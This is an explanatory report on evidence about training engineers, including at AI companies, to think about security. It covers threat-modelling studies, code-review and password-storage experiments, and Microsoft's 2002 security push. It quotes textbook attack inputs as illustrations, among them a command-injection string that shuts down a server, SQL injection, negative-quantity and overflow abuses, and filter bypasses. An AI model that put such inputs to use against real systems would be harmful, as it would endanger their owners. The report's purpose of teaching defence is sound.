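Stevens and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for people with more education or experience, or in particular jobs, but 25 people are too few to show that beginners do just as well. For instance, the estimated odds of accurately identifying the center of gravity were 3.8 times as high for participants with 11 to 15 years in IT as for those with five years or less. The confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 55, so experience might have been a handicap or an enormous help.

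### A month later

After 30 days, 20 of the 25 said they had made the method's ideas part of their daily routine, and 21 said they had put at least one of their own defences in place. Of the five who hadn't adopted it, four were too busy and one wanted more practice.

The researchers had stayed away for those 30 days, but the participants had prompted each other to keep using the method. Within a week of the individual sessions, six of them had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of "urgent priorities" for fixing the weaknesses they had found, and managers later made the board official. This was good for the city, but it makes it hard to know how many people would have kept using the method on their own.

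The participants also took a short test with three answer choices per question. They got 69 per cent right just after the training and 78 per cent a month later. By then, all 25 could identify a critical vulnerability, but only 13 could identify a critical capability, compared with about eight expected from guessing. It seems that people can get some use out of the threat-modelling questions without mastering the vocabulary, so a trainer with only an hour could probably drop some of the terms.

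### The 541 intrusion attempts

The participants proposed 147 defences. They said a third were new and another 31 per cent improved on something the city already had. Cyber Command acted on many of them, and after 120 days the researchers examined its logs to see what three of the changes had achieved.

Four participants had recommended installing more detection software in parts of the network that Cyber Command couldn't see well. Technicians put it on 1,331 machines, where it detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical. Stevens and colleagues describe all 541 as blocked, but in their more detailed account, the software identified the attempts and staff verified and responded to them. The engineer in charge of the software believed that any of them could otherwise have led to a successful attack or put a system out of action.

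Seven participants had recommended multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. Cyber Command tried it on 80 accounts, and it stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. One participant had suggested paying outsiders to look for flaws. In a 24-hour trial, 17 security researchers found three flaws in a public web server.

These benefits are real, but they measure the defences rather than the training. Detection software on 1,331 previously unmonitored machines will find attacks no matter who suggested it or how they thought of it. Nobody can say how much the number of successful attacks fell, because nobody had been monitoring those machines before. The best-known results also came from a few people's suggestions. A company could get similar benefits from two hours of training even if most of its engineers soon forgot it, as long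 as a few had good ideas and a manager acted on them.

The study had no control group, so the method itself may have contributed little. Participants spent up to an hour explaining their work to an attentive interviewer, after their managers had told them that the city would use the findings. Those conversations might have produced much the same list without any talk of centers of gravity. Cyber Command was also new and absorbed the city's existing cybersecurity division halfway through the study, so it might have bought new defences anyway.

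Stevens and colleagues attribute the three changes to the training. Co-author Colin Ahern worked at Cyber Command, so he was well placed to judge, though he also had a stake in the answer. They could have checked fairly easily by giving some of the 42 employees who didn't complete the study an hour with an interviewer and a blank sheet of paper instead of the training.

Still, the training, or at least the time it set aside, seems to have led people to act on what they already knew. Stevens and colleagues point out that many of the defences were straightforward, and that the city had met its compliance standards without adopting them. Security engineers in 2017 already knew about multi-factor authentication, for example. This fits Kelsey's experience with designers, who often knew everything they needed to find a flaw but hadn't asked the question. In his later dissertation, *Optimizing Proactive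 Measures for Security Operations*, Stevens (2020) added that security habits also need follow-up training and changes in how people communicate to take hold.

Product engineers at an AI company would probably find it harder to act on their ideas than Cyber Command's security analysts did. Closing security holes was part of the analysts' job, but a product engineer would have to take time from the features her manager is waiting for, and she may need another team's permission.

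### Trials with software developers

Weir, Becker and Blair (2022) addressed this problem in *Incorporating software security* by running workshops for 88 developers in eight organisations. The workshops took about five hours in total. The developers first played a game in which they acted as product managers and chose which defences to pay for. Then they discussed their own project, starting from the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?", and voted on which threats were most likely and most damaging. In the last workshop, they worked out how to present the remedies to their managers as benefits.

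The researchers gave the developers no lesson in threat modelling, because they wanted to see whether developers needed one. All eight groups produced a ranked list of threats. Before the workshops, two groups were assessing threats in their projects, and about three months later six were. Groups with little security expertise gained the most, which is encouraging for product engineers, although expert groups had less room to improve.

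Who led the workshop also seems to have mattered. Weir and colleagues scored each group's use of threat assessment from 0 (no mention of it) to 4 (used in every new project). Scores rose by an average of three points in the four groups led by their own line managers, and by half a point in the two led by developers. With so few groups, this could be chance, but managers also have more power to change how a team works.

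These results come from interviews, again without a control group. Weir and colleagues also could not check whether the lists of threats were accurate or complete. They argued that getting a threat assessment wrong does much less harm than not doing one. Their argument is reasonable for a team that would otherwise do nothing, but less so for one that guards model weights and might stop looking for threats once it had a list.

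Weir, Becker and colleagues followed developers for longer in an earlier trial, *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*. They gave teams in three organisations six hours of workshops over three months and interviewed them again after a year. They report that the improvements lasted. Like the New York researchers, they had no untrained team for comparison. But they asked the team leaders at the start what security improvements they were already planning, so that they wouldn't credit the workshops with those, and the New York researchers could have done the same.

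Weir and colleagues also describe two attempts by other researchers that went badly. In one, a consultant showed 37 members of a large project what was wrong with their software but offered few solutions. In the other, consultants challenged and taught a team of about 15 developers, but the developers were under pressure to add features and had little attention left for security. The New York participants, by contrast, wrote their own solutions, which their managers wanted.

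Universities have scored students' threat models, but the scores are hard to interpret. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* reports on students at Purdue University who wrote threat models using STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft developed. One term, their teacher added a lecture on how the parts of a system affect each other. The researchers scored five team projects from that term and five from each of two earlier terms, on a scale from 0 to 3. For thinking about the system as a whole, the teams that had the lecture averaged 2.55, while those from the two earlier terms averaged 1.65 and 1.45. But that term's assignment also asked directly about risks that arise between components, so the later teams may have scored higher simply because they answered that question.

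*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) sets out a plan to test whether a diagram of the system, or help from a language model, makes people better at telling real threats from bogus ones. For the pilot, the researchers prepared four and a half hours of training before the task. The experiment varies the diagram and the language model but not the training, so it can't show whether people would have done as well without it.

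## Experiments on whether software developers notice security flaws

The staff of New York City Cyber Command defended computers for a living, whereas an AI company would mostly be training software developers. Developers will probably learn security thinking faster than, for example, recruiters or accountants. They already spend much of their time looking for edge cases, the unusual inputs that make a program misbehave, such as an empty list or the date 29 February. They know how systems work inside, so a trainer can skip the basics. They also get quick feedback, since a test can show them within minutes that they were wrong.

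Schneier, by contrast, blamed the poor security of voting machines, payment cards and medical devices on designers who were so busy making the products work that they didn't notice how someone could make them fail. If he is right, experienced developers have years of practice in the wrong habit. The argument from feedback also has a gap. A website that stores passwords in plain text still logs its users in, so it passes every ordinary test. Its developer may learn of the mistake only when a thief copies the password file, possibly years later.

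### A negative number in the holiday system

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program online. Of these, 105 had developed software professionally for at least three years. The change was about 140 lines and added a feature for managing employees' holidays. The researchers described the experiment as research into code review and didn't mention security.

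Both versions of the change accepted input from users without checking that it was safe. The researchers randomly assigned 80 reviewers to a version open to SQL injection. It pasted whatever the user typed as an employee number into a database query, so a user could type a fragment of query language that changed what the query did. The other 66 reviewers got a version that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. This second flaw is less well known than SQL injection, which is a textbook attack, although the two have the same cause and similar remedies.

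After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. The table shows how many people found the flaw at each stage.

| Result | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it without a warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
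| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Every developer understands negative numbers, but two-thirds of the second group never thought of one, even after the researchers told them something was wrong.

The experiment also bears on whether looking for edge cases helps developers find security flaws. Braz and colleagues had planted an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and across the experiment they found no significant relationship between finding that bug and finding the security flaw. In the group with the unchecked quantity, 37 of the 66 reviewers found the ordinary bug, but only 14 found the security flaw in the first review. Some said they had missed the unchecked quantity because they took the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

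Professional testers seem to have a similar difficulty. *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports that Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 ethical hackers and software testers and found the hackers better at finding vulnerabilities, although looking for faults is a tester's job.

The warning helped some people. One explained that he had at first been looking "mainly for good programming practices". But everyone who took a second look had been warned, so some of the 20 extra discoveries may have come from rereading the code. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second look, which suggests that rereading alone didn't help much, though by then people were looking for something else.

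Reviewers did better in the first round if they said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code, or if they reviewed code often. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. In a simple comparison, reviewers who had taken security courses were more likely to spot the SQL injection, but courses had no significant effect in an analysis that controlled for other differences between reviewers.

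The reviewers had little at stake, since their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. An engineer reviewing code that guards model weights would presumably take more care. But a lack of care doesn't fully explain the results, because the same reviewers found the ordinary bug about half the time.

### Blind spots and experience

Oliveira and colleagues looked more closely at experience. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They call ready-made functions through an application programming interface (API), and they tend to trust those functions. In this research, a blind spot is a misunderstanding about such a function that can lead a developer to write insecure code.

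Oliveira and colleagues gave short Java puzzles to 109 developers (70 professionals and 39 advanced students). Each developer got four puzzles with a blind spot and two without. The researchers told participants the study was about how developers interpret and reason about code.

In one puzzle, a program changes a server's date by passing the user's text to the operating system as part of a command. Participants had to choose what would happen if the user could enter any text. The right answer was that the program might do more than change the date. For example, a user who typed a date followed by "&& shutdown /s" would also shut down the server.

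The odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for puzzles with a blind spot as for those without (odds ratio 0.44). But the developers didn't rate the blind-spot puzzles as harder or less familiar, and they were about equally confident in their answers to both kinds. This is a problem for trainers because engineers can't rely on a feeling of difficulty to know when to slow down and think about attackers.

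Years of programming, technical knowledge and Java skill did not predict who would solve the blind-spot puzzles. The result for years of programming is weak because the confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.15 to 4.45, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. The estimates for technical knowledge and Java skill were much more precise, and both were close to no effect.

Openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, was the only characteristic that predicted success. Each extra point for openness on the questionnaire raised the odds of a better score by about 18 per cent. The professionals whom Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed had also mentioned curiosity. A two-week course can't do much to change engineers' personalities, but a company could consider curiosity when deciding whom to train first.

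*Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, a later replication by Brun, Lin and colleagues, tested 129 new developers on 22 Python APIs. Blind spots again made it harder to reason correctly about the code. Brun and colleagues concluded that experience and education alone don't overcome the problem, and that developers need tools that point out blind spots as they write code.

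*Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent replication. The researchers gave eight puzzles each to 37 freelance Python programmers recruited in late 2023. The odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high when a puzzle contained a blind spot. Neither programming experience nor security knowledge predicted success. The sample was small, but for both experience and knowledge, the data fitted "no effect" more than ten times as well as an effect. The freelancers also tended to think they were less likely than the average developer to write vulnerable code.

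In one experiment, however, more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, in which Acar and colleagues gave 307 GitHub users three security-related programming tasks. This result could fit with the blind-spot studies if experience helps people carry out a security task more than it helps them notice that they have one. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

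### Passwords for a start-up that didn't exist

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) had 20 computer science students program the registration page of a social network for a university. A second study added 20 more students. The instructions asked half of the 40 students to store passwords securely, and 12 of those 20 achieved at least some security. None of the 20 whose instructions didn't mention security achieved any, although two tried and gave up.

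Fifteen of the 28 students who failed said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. For the 2019 study, the researchers therefore posed as a start-up that ran a website for sharing sports photographs and had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers, who had been developing software for eight years on average, and offered them €100 or €200.

The real employer made little difference. Of the 21 freelancers whom the researchers asked for secure storage, 13 provided it in their first submission, compared with four of the 21 whom they didn't ask. The researchers left out one freelancer who had guessed that it was a study. Neither the higher fee nor more experience with Java had a significant effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

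Eighteen freelancers delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, and the researchers asked each of them whether they could also store the passwords securely. They typically took about three hours to send new code, and the researchers counted 12 of the new versions as secure. One freelancer, who called the request "a piece of cake", finished in ten minutes.

A company could fix less of its software by asking than these results suggest, because the researchers' standard for "secure" was low. They accepted MD5, an old one-way hash that computers can calculate so fast that a thief can test enormous numbers of guesses. They also accepted hashes without a salt, a string of random characters that the program mixes into each password so that a thief can't use a ready-made table of answers. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, and nobody got more than 6. Of the 12 people who added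 security on request, four scored 6 and the other eight scored 1 or 2; the man who finished in ten minutes scored 1.

The remaining six didn't meet even the low standard. Three used Base64, a way of rewriting text in different characters that anyone can reverse. One of them believed the result was "very tough to decrypt". The other three used encryption that anyone with the key could undo, the mistake in Yudkowsky's example of the password file. Across the study, most of the freelancers who chose this method built the key from the website's name, so a thief might not have had to search for it.

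These developers couldn't have told a trainer what they needed to learn. Thirty freelancers said afterwards that they stored passwords securely even when nobody asked them to, but 14 of them had sent an insecure first version. One freelancer who used MD5 reasoned that he had used it many times without a security problem, though a developer might well see no problem until the passwords are stolen. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also found that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

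The freelancers were paid little and worked alone, with no colleague to review their code, so they probably did worse than a well-paid team at an AI company would. But Ivory and colleagues report that simple requests for security have improved the work of professional developers, not just of students and freelancers.

### Not knowing how, and not thinking of it

A developer who writes insecure code may lack the skill to do better, or may have it and not think to use it. The freelancer who trusted Base64 lacked the skill, while the one who produced excellent password storage within minutes of being asked already had it.

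Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, make a similar distinction with a model from behavioural science, which they used in interviews with 28 software practitioners. In this model, people need capability, motivation and opportunity before they will do something. Opportunity includes time, suitable tools and colleagues who take security seriously. An engineer who can write secure code and intends to may still not do it in the week before a release.

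If the problem is that developers don't think of security, the fix can be very quick, because one sentence in the instructions raised the number of secure first submissions from four to 13. But the reminder has to reach people while they are doing the work. Naiakshina and colleagues put theirs in the job description, and Braz and colleagues gave theirs just before the second review. Neither experiment shows that engineers will remember a talk they heard months earlier. A company would probably do better to put a question about attackers in every design document and code review, though engineers may stop reading a question they see every day.

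Teaching a missing skill takes longer, and how much longer depends on the skill. An engineer doesn't need to understand cryptography to store passwords securely. In the student studies, everyone who produced a secure solution had copied and pasted code, and most of the highest scores came from people who used a library that handled the details. A rule to use that library might take five minutes to teach.

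It is much harder to teach people to spot flaws that nobody has shown them. Braz and colleagues recommend teaching with concrete attacks, because reviewers remembered SQL injection so much better than the general principle behind it. This would probably work for the attacks in the course. But the reviewers who knew about SQL injection had already met one example of unchecked input, and that doesn't seem to have been enough to make other examples obvious to them. A company that taught ten attacks in an afternoon could expect its engineers to improve quickly at spotting those ten, but should be cautious about expecting the same for attacks it hadn't taught.

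In the code-review experiment, 20 of the 80 people who had missed a flaw found it after being warned. So at most a quarter of those failures came from not having security in mind. The other 60 people needed something more specific than a reminder, even if only the question "What if the number is negative?"

The experiments by Braz, Oliveira, Naiakshina, Ivory and their colleagues don't show whether developers learn to think about security faster than other staff, because none of them gave both groups the same training and compared the results. The New York study taught technicians alongside managers and administrators, but it was too small to compare them. The experiments on developers do make it unlikely that they already have the habit of thinking about security. They may still learn it more easily, because a developer who has just seen the negative-number attack needs no help to understand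 it or to write the missing check.

That advantage would probably be confined to software, and whether technical staff resist phishing better than their colleagues is a separate question.

### Champions and abuser stories

In a LessWrong post on lessons from software security failures, a veteran of offensive and defensive security who started in 2000 describes teaching developers the security mindset. This was difficult with most of them, but he found that a team's chances improved greatly once it had one or two security champions.

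In a company with 1,000 engineers in teams of eight, training one champion per team for two weeks would take about five person-years, compared with 40 to train everyone. The company could also choose champions who are already curious about how things fail, rather than try to create that curiosity in everyone.

Champions may also influence their colleagues more than a course would. Oliveira and colleagues cite a survey of professional developers by Witschey and colleagues, in which peer influence and frequent contact with security experts mattered more to the adoption of security tools than security education did.

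But a champion can only help with work he sees. He can help with code, which colleagues usually review before it goes into use, but not with a chat message asking an engineer for a training log, which the engineer answers alone. A company that relied on champions would still have to train everyone else to deal with deception and protect secrets.

The veteran also describes an exercise for the whole team. Developers often plan their work with user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user wants to do, such as ordering goods from a shop. For each user story, he asked for at least three "abuser stories" describing how somebody could misuse the new feature. For example, someone might put program code in the order details, try to pay minus $100 to see whether the shop sends a refund, or order 2^64 + 1 items, which is more than a 64-bit number can hold.

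The last of these closely resembles the flaw that 45 of the 66 reviewers missed. Writing abuser stories might have helped them, because inventing a particular abuse is a more definite task than looking for an unknown kind of vulnerability. The veteran gives no measurements, but researchers could test his exercise by giving half of a group of reviewers a general warning, asking the other half to write three abuser stories, and counting the flaws each half finds.

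Suppose a team at an AI company adds a button that lets researchers share the charts from a training run by sending a link. The team might write that a former employee still has the link, that somebody pastes it into a conversation with an outside contractor, and that a stranger works out one run's address from another's. Writing these would take a few minutes, and each suggests a change to the design, such as making every visitor log in. The exercise also reminds the team to think about security at the start of each new piece of work, which seems to be when the reminder is needed.

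Developers who know about an attack may still fix the flaw badly. The veteran tested one organisation's defences every year and always reported the same flaw, which let an attacker run code in other people's browsers. After each test the developers added filters to block what he had typed, and the next year he got round them. They needed to change how the program displayed text from users, so that browsers would never treat it as code. Adding filters in this way is an example of what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, and a champion with a list of attacks but little understanding of design could easily encourage it.

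In the veteran's experience, the most reliable predictor of an organisation's rate of security defects was support from its leaders, by which he meant incentives. One company he worked for threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it. Such a threat could discourage people from recording defects, so it would have to be combined with some reward for reporting them. His experience fits the earlier workshops with developers, where groups led by their own managers improved most, and it suggests that training will achieve little in a team whose manager rewards only speed.

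### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them, so engineers there spend less time writing code and more time requesting and checking it. This makes the ability to notice flaws in code they didn't write more important. Braz and Oliveira tested this ability, but people wrote the code in both experiments, and an AI system may make different mistakes.

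The volume of AI-written code is likely to make flaws harder to notice. The reviewers of the holiday system had about 140 lines to read, and Braz and colleagues note that larger changes are harder to review because they strain the reviewer's memory and attention. An AI system can produce thousands of lines in an afternoon. Frequent reviewers did better in the holiday system experiment, so engineers who check code all day might improve, though they might also become careless.

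An engineer who instructs an AI system is in much the same position as the imaginary start-up was with its freelancers. The start-up's staff played a client who knew little about security. They didn't mention security to half of the freelancers, and when they did ask for it later, they accepted anything that looked like a hash. A real client who did this would have ended up with several password files that a thief could crack. An engineer needs to remember to ask for security and to be able to tell a good answer from one that only looks right. Remembering to ask is quick to teach, and a reminder is quick to build into the company's tools. But the freelancers lacked the skill of judging the answer, and an engineer may get less practice at it if he no longer writes such code himself.

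The replication by Ivory and colleagues may have accidentally tested people working with AI. Besides the code puzzles, the freelancers took a short reasoning test with questions that have tempting wrong answers. On the original test, 78 per cent got everything right, compared with 17 per cent in the study that introduced it. The researchers suspected that some had used a chatbot, and found that ChatGPT could solve six of the seven questions they had drawn from that test and a newer version. If the freelancers also used a chatbot on the code puzzles, the chatbot didn't remove their blind spots. But nobody knows whether they did, and the chatbots of late 2023 were much weaker than current ones.

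## Microsoft's two-month halt to train its Windows developers in 2002

At the start of February 2002, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features and told thousands of engineers to look for security flaws. They had just taken a short class on writing secure code. They worked in teams, with experts to consult and the company's chairman insisting that security came first, whereas the freelancers who stored passwords badly had worked alone for a client who might never mention security.

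### Two years of training that hadn't been enough

In July 2001 a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) called Code Red attacked Windows machines. It infected more than 300,000 of them in two weeks, according to an ABC News figure in Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. After another worm, Nimda, Microsoft gave customers tools to lock down their systems. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, saw the tools as a short-term response.

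Microsoft had been training developers in security since early 2000. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described a central team that worked on security through education, tools, testing and better processes. Michael Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc still received so many emails with basic security questions that they wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, to answer them. Steve Lipner said in September 2002 that the team had helped developers review their code throughout the making of Windows XP (Stevenson, *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*). By the end of 2001, the team had decided that this wasn't enough for the next server version of Windows.

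In November and December 2001, another group at Microsoft took the more drastic step of stopping all work except security. The group, between one and two thousand people working on a component called the Common Language Runtime, continued until they were satisfied that it was safe to ship. Lipner's team drew up a similar plan for Windows, and senior managers had approved it by the end of December.

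Howard also spent two hours that month explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a copy of the book. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalls that Gates wrote the following Monday to say he had loved it. On 15 January 2002, Gates sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, explained that security would now take precedence over features. It was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but Cherry thought it had a better chance of succeeding than the others because it came from the top of the company. A reporter at The Register was less impressed, writing that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get a change to the email program Outlook that Gates had cited as progress.

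So the memo didn't begin the planning for the halt. It did make it much harder for a manager with a deadline to refuse.

### How many people stopped, and for how long

Published figures differ on how many people were involved and how long the halt lasted. USENIX's lecture slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* cites a *New York Times* report from two days after the memo that 7,000 programmers would stop development for February. In September, Lipner reported that 8,500 people had been trained and that the halt had lasted through February and March. On the memo's first anniversary, Microsoft (2003) said that more than 11,000 people had been trained and that the halt had lasted more than two months. Three months later, Microsoft (2003) gave the figures as more than 11,000 Windows engineers and ten weeks.

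Lipner's figures are probably the best for Windows, since he helped lead the push and reported them within months. They are also consistent with the size of the room, which held about 950 people and which his team filled ten times, for a total of at most 9,500. The figure of 11,000 may include staff from other products, whom Microsoft also trained in 2002, and the ten weeks may include the training itself. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) gives the length as two months.

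About four people taught all 8,500 in the last week of January. They gave separate courses to developers, testers and program managers, and Microsoft also trained the people who write its product documentation. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) gives half a day as the typical length of a security class.

There were 41 working days from 1 February to the end of March 2002, so the half-day class added little more than 1 per cent to the time each engineer spent on the push. For 8,500 people, the class took about 17 person-years and the halt about 1,400. The Windows division spent more than $100 million on security in the year after the memo. An AI company would have fewer people to stop (Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026), but the ratio is a reason to doubt that a half-day class alone would reproduce Microsoft's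 results.

### What the engineers did for two months

Teams started with threat models to decide where to look first. They also reviewed code, attacked their own product and looked for features they could switch off. Lipner's team had built a database so that every file in Windows would have a developer who checked it against a list and signed off on it. By the end of March, the teams had made several design changes and started to fix the flaws they had found. The remaining work continued alongside normal development.

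Windows came with a great deal of sample code, which doesn't run as part of the operating system. The teams gave all of it the highest priority for review because Microsoft knew that customers would copy it into their own programs with as few changes as possible. A flaw in a sample would therefore spread to software that Microsoft had never seen.

Other changes removed opportunities for attack. Microsoft dropped Universal Plug and Play, which helps a home computer find nearby devices, because a server doesn't need it. It turned off more than 20 services by default or restricted what they could do. It kept some old features that customers still relied on, but disabled those too. When Lipner tried to copy his files to another machine before rebuilding a test system, the new Windows blocked him because shared folders were now read-only by default.

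A change to how Windows loads shared code files comes close to the deeper half of Yudkowsky's distinction. Earlier versions looked for such a file in the folder where a program was working before the system folder, so an attacker who put a malicious file with the right name in the working folder could have Windows run it. The new versions searched the system folder first. Attackers weren't supposed to be able to put a file in the working folder, but even if one did, the file would do nothing.

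Teams working on other products, including Office and the SQL Server database, held their own halts of one to two months between March and about July.

### Fewer security bulletins

Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), published a week after the memo, proposed judging Microsoft by what it achieved. The company later offered a comparison of security bulletin counts for Windows 2000, released before the push, and Windows Server 2003, released in April 2003. Microsoft issues these bulletins when it fixes flaws in products already on sale.

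Howard reported on a Microsoft blog in 2004 that "critical" or "important" bulletins in each product's first 320 days had fallen 78 per cent, from 40 to 9. Lipner and Howard's 2005 paper compared the full year after each release. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives the counts for that comparison as 62 and 24, a fall of 61 per cent.

These pairs of numbers are hard to reconcile. If both were counted the same way, Microsoft issued 22 more bulletins for Windows 2000 in the last 45 days of the year and 15 more for Windows Server 2003, which had only nine in the previous ten months. Microsoft probably changed how it counted. It had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it had to rate those bulletins afterwards, which left room for judgment. Still, the fall is large on either count.

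Microsoft issues a bulletin only after somebody finds a flaw and the company learns of it. Outsiders may have paid less attention to the new server system because it had few users, or more because Microsoft had advertised it as secure. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) observed that Microsoft was still issuing patches in the week of the launch, and expected no slowdown for several years. Howard later conceded in an article for Microsoft that the merits of vulnerability counts were debatable, but he thought they were the only concrete measure available. He and Lipner also thought it was too early to claim conclusively that the new process had made Microsoft's software more secure.

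An AI company wouldn't have even this measure for most of what it needs to protect. Thousands of outsiders test Windows and many report the flaws they find, but a spy who gets into a store of model weights won't report it.

### How much of this was the training

Much of the improvement would have reached customers even if the engineers had learned nothing. Microsoft completely redesigned its web server, and Windows Server 2003 left it turned off unless the customer installed it. In the next two years Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the web server, for a part that wasn't installed by default.

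Microsoft also had tools that looked for buffer overruns, the mistake that crashed the students' banking program when they typed a very long passphrase. One of them, PREfix, searched the entire Windows code base every couple of weeks. After the push, Microsoft built the new system with a compiler setting that makes many overruns cause an error instead of running an attacker's code, regardless of how careful the developer was.

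But people had to decide what to remove and where to look, and the training may have helped them decide. Microsoft reported that teams found half of all the bugs identified in the push while analysing their threat models. This suggests that thousands of engineers could learn to use at least part of an attacker's way of thinking within weeks. However, Microsoft didn't say how many bugs that was, and teams may have found the easiest flaws through threat modelling because they did it first.

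Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the class separately from that of the halt. When Microsoft moved on to its other products, it could have given some teams the class several months before their halt and counted the flaws they fixed in between. This would have shown what training does for engineers who still have features to deliver. Instead, all the teams followed the same basic plan. The closest comparison is from 2000 to 2001, when the central team offered training without a halt and judged the results insufficient.

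Lipner and Howard thought live training worked best when a whole team took it just before a security push, because the team also learned from carrying out the push while everyone around them was concentrating on security. They based this on the opinions of Microsoft's central security team rather than on a measurement, but it is plausible. A Windows engineer who missed something could learn from a colleague, whereas the developers in the code-review experiment had to find one flaw alone in an unfamiliar change.

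*Chapter 5. Stage 0* of Howard and Lipner's book (O'Reilly) credits the programme's success to executive support and, nearly as much, to an educated workforce. Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security business, told eWeek in *Securing Windows Server 2003* that what mattered was the combination of training, testing and secure coding.

Hernan (2008), in *SDL training*, is more sceptical about classes, although he ran Microsoft's security training for years and taught much of it himself. He once handed out dozens of peaches in a class on fuzz testing, which means feeding a program malformed input to make it fail. When he saw people reading their email, he pointed at them and asked a question. Even on his best days, he was sure most of his audience wouldn't set urgent work aside for weeks to apply what he had taught.

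Hernan concludes from two of his subjects that "training alone is not a change agent". Fuzz testing spread through the company. Engineers wrote their own tools for it, executives gave awards for the best ones, and there were specific requirements to meet. His class on estimating how many defects remain in a product was nearly his best-reviewed, but it changed almost nothing, because the company had no good tools for making the estimates and hadn't decided what to do with them. A test manager also had little to gain from an accurate estimate. His example should worry any trainer who relies on participants' ratings, as the New York researchers partly did.

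### Making the push permanent

Microsoft turned the emergency measures into a permanent process called the Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine (*Microsoft's Steve Lipner*) that the meeting to make it compulsory ended early because Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said they were going to do it and wouldn't discuss it any more. The SDL took effect on 1 July 2004, a little over two years after the security push.

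The SDL spread the work of the push over a product's whole development. Each team got an adviser from the central security group, whom Microsoft called a "security buddy". Developers made threat models while designing the product and ran the scanning tools while writing it. Near the end they held another security push. Then the central group, which hadn't built the product, reported in a Final Security Review whether it was ready for customers. The rules covered any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation, but exempted products such as stand-alone games for young children.

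Engineers whose products came under the SDL also had to take security training every year. Lipner and Howard argue that even fully competent engineers need updating because attacks change. For instance, integer overflows, which happen when a number grows too large for the space a program has reserved for it, had become much more important in the previous four years.

They also advise that if the final review finds a pattern of flaws, the team should correct the cause, perhaps by improving its training. This is more useful than a yearly class alone, because it shows which lessons engineers aren't applying. The design of the SDL suggests that Microsoft didn't expect the effect of one push to last, but it doesn't show how quickly that effect wore off. The company doesn't appear to have published any test of what its engineers remembered a year later.

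Some of the security skill stayed with specialists. Six years after the push, Shostack (2008) listed complaints about threat modelling under the SDL, including that it only worked with an expert in the room and that it was hard to tell whether a threat model was complete. The software itself may have kept improving. Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* credits the SDL with helping to bring critical vulnerabilities in 2011 to their lowest level in five years.

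### The intrusion of 2023

In *Talking to… Michael Howard Discusses the Secure Windows Initiative*, from March 2003, Howard told Wiechers that security had once been the concern of a small group of specialists but was now part of daily work in Microsoft's product groups. In 2024, a US government board reached a very different conclusion about the company.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft ran for its customers. The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary (Friedman, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Exchange intrusion*). The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major attacks for the US government, published its findings in April 2024. It blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in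 need of an overhaul (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The board also found that Microsoft had given too low a priority to investment in security and to rigorous risk management (Claims Journal, 2024).

The board's criticism is weak evidence that the engineers of 2002 had forgotten their training. Many had presumably left, and the company now ran online services for its customers, whereas the push had dealt mainly with flaws in software that customers ran themselves. The board's complaint about investment was also aimed more at managers than at programmers. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, blames a loss of commitment at about the time Microsoft began to treat security as a business, though its author was judging from outside the company.

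The finding is still evidence against the idea that a permanent process will preserve a security culture. Microsoft kept the SDL, the process that grew out of the push, and 20 years later described it as fundamental to its products. The board found the company's security culture inadequate even though the process was still in place.

The 2023 intrusion is in one respect a closer parallel for an AI company than the push. An AI company keeps its model weights on running systems that intruders want to enter, so reviewing the code it ships to customers would protect only part of what it has to lose. Under a more recent programme, the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft requires teams to name an owner for each security fix, have others review whether it will last, and build in a way of enforcing it. This makes the fix less likely to disappear when the engineer who made it moves to another team.

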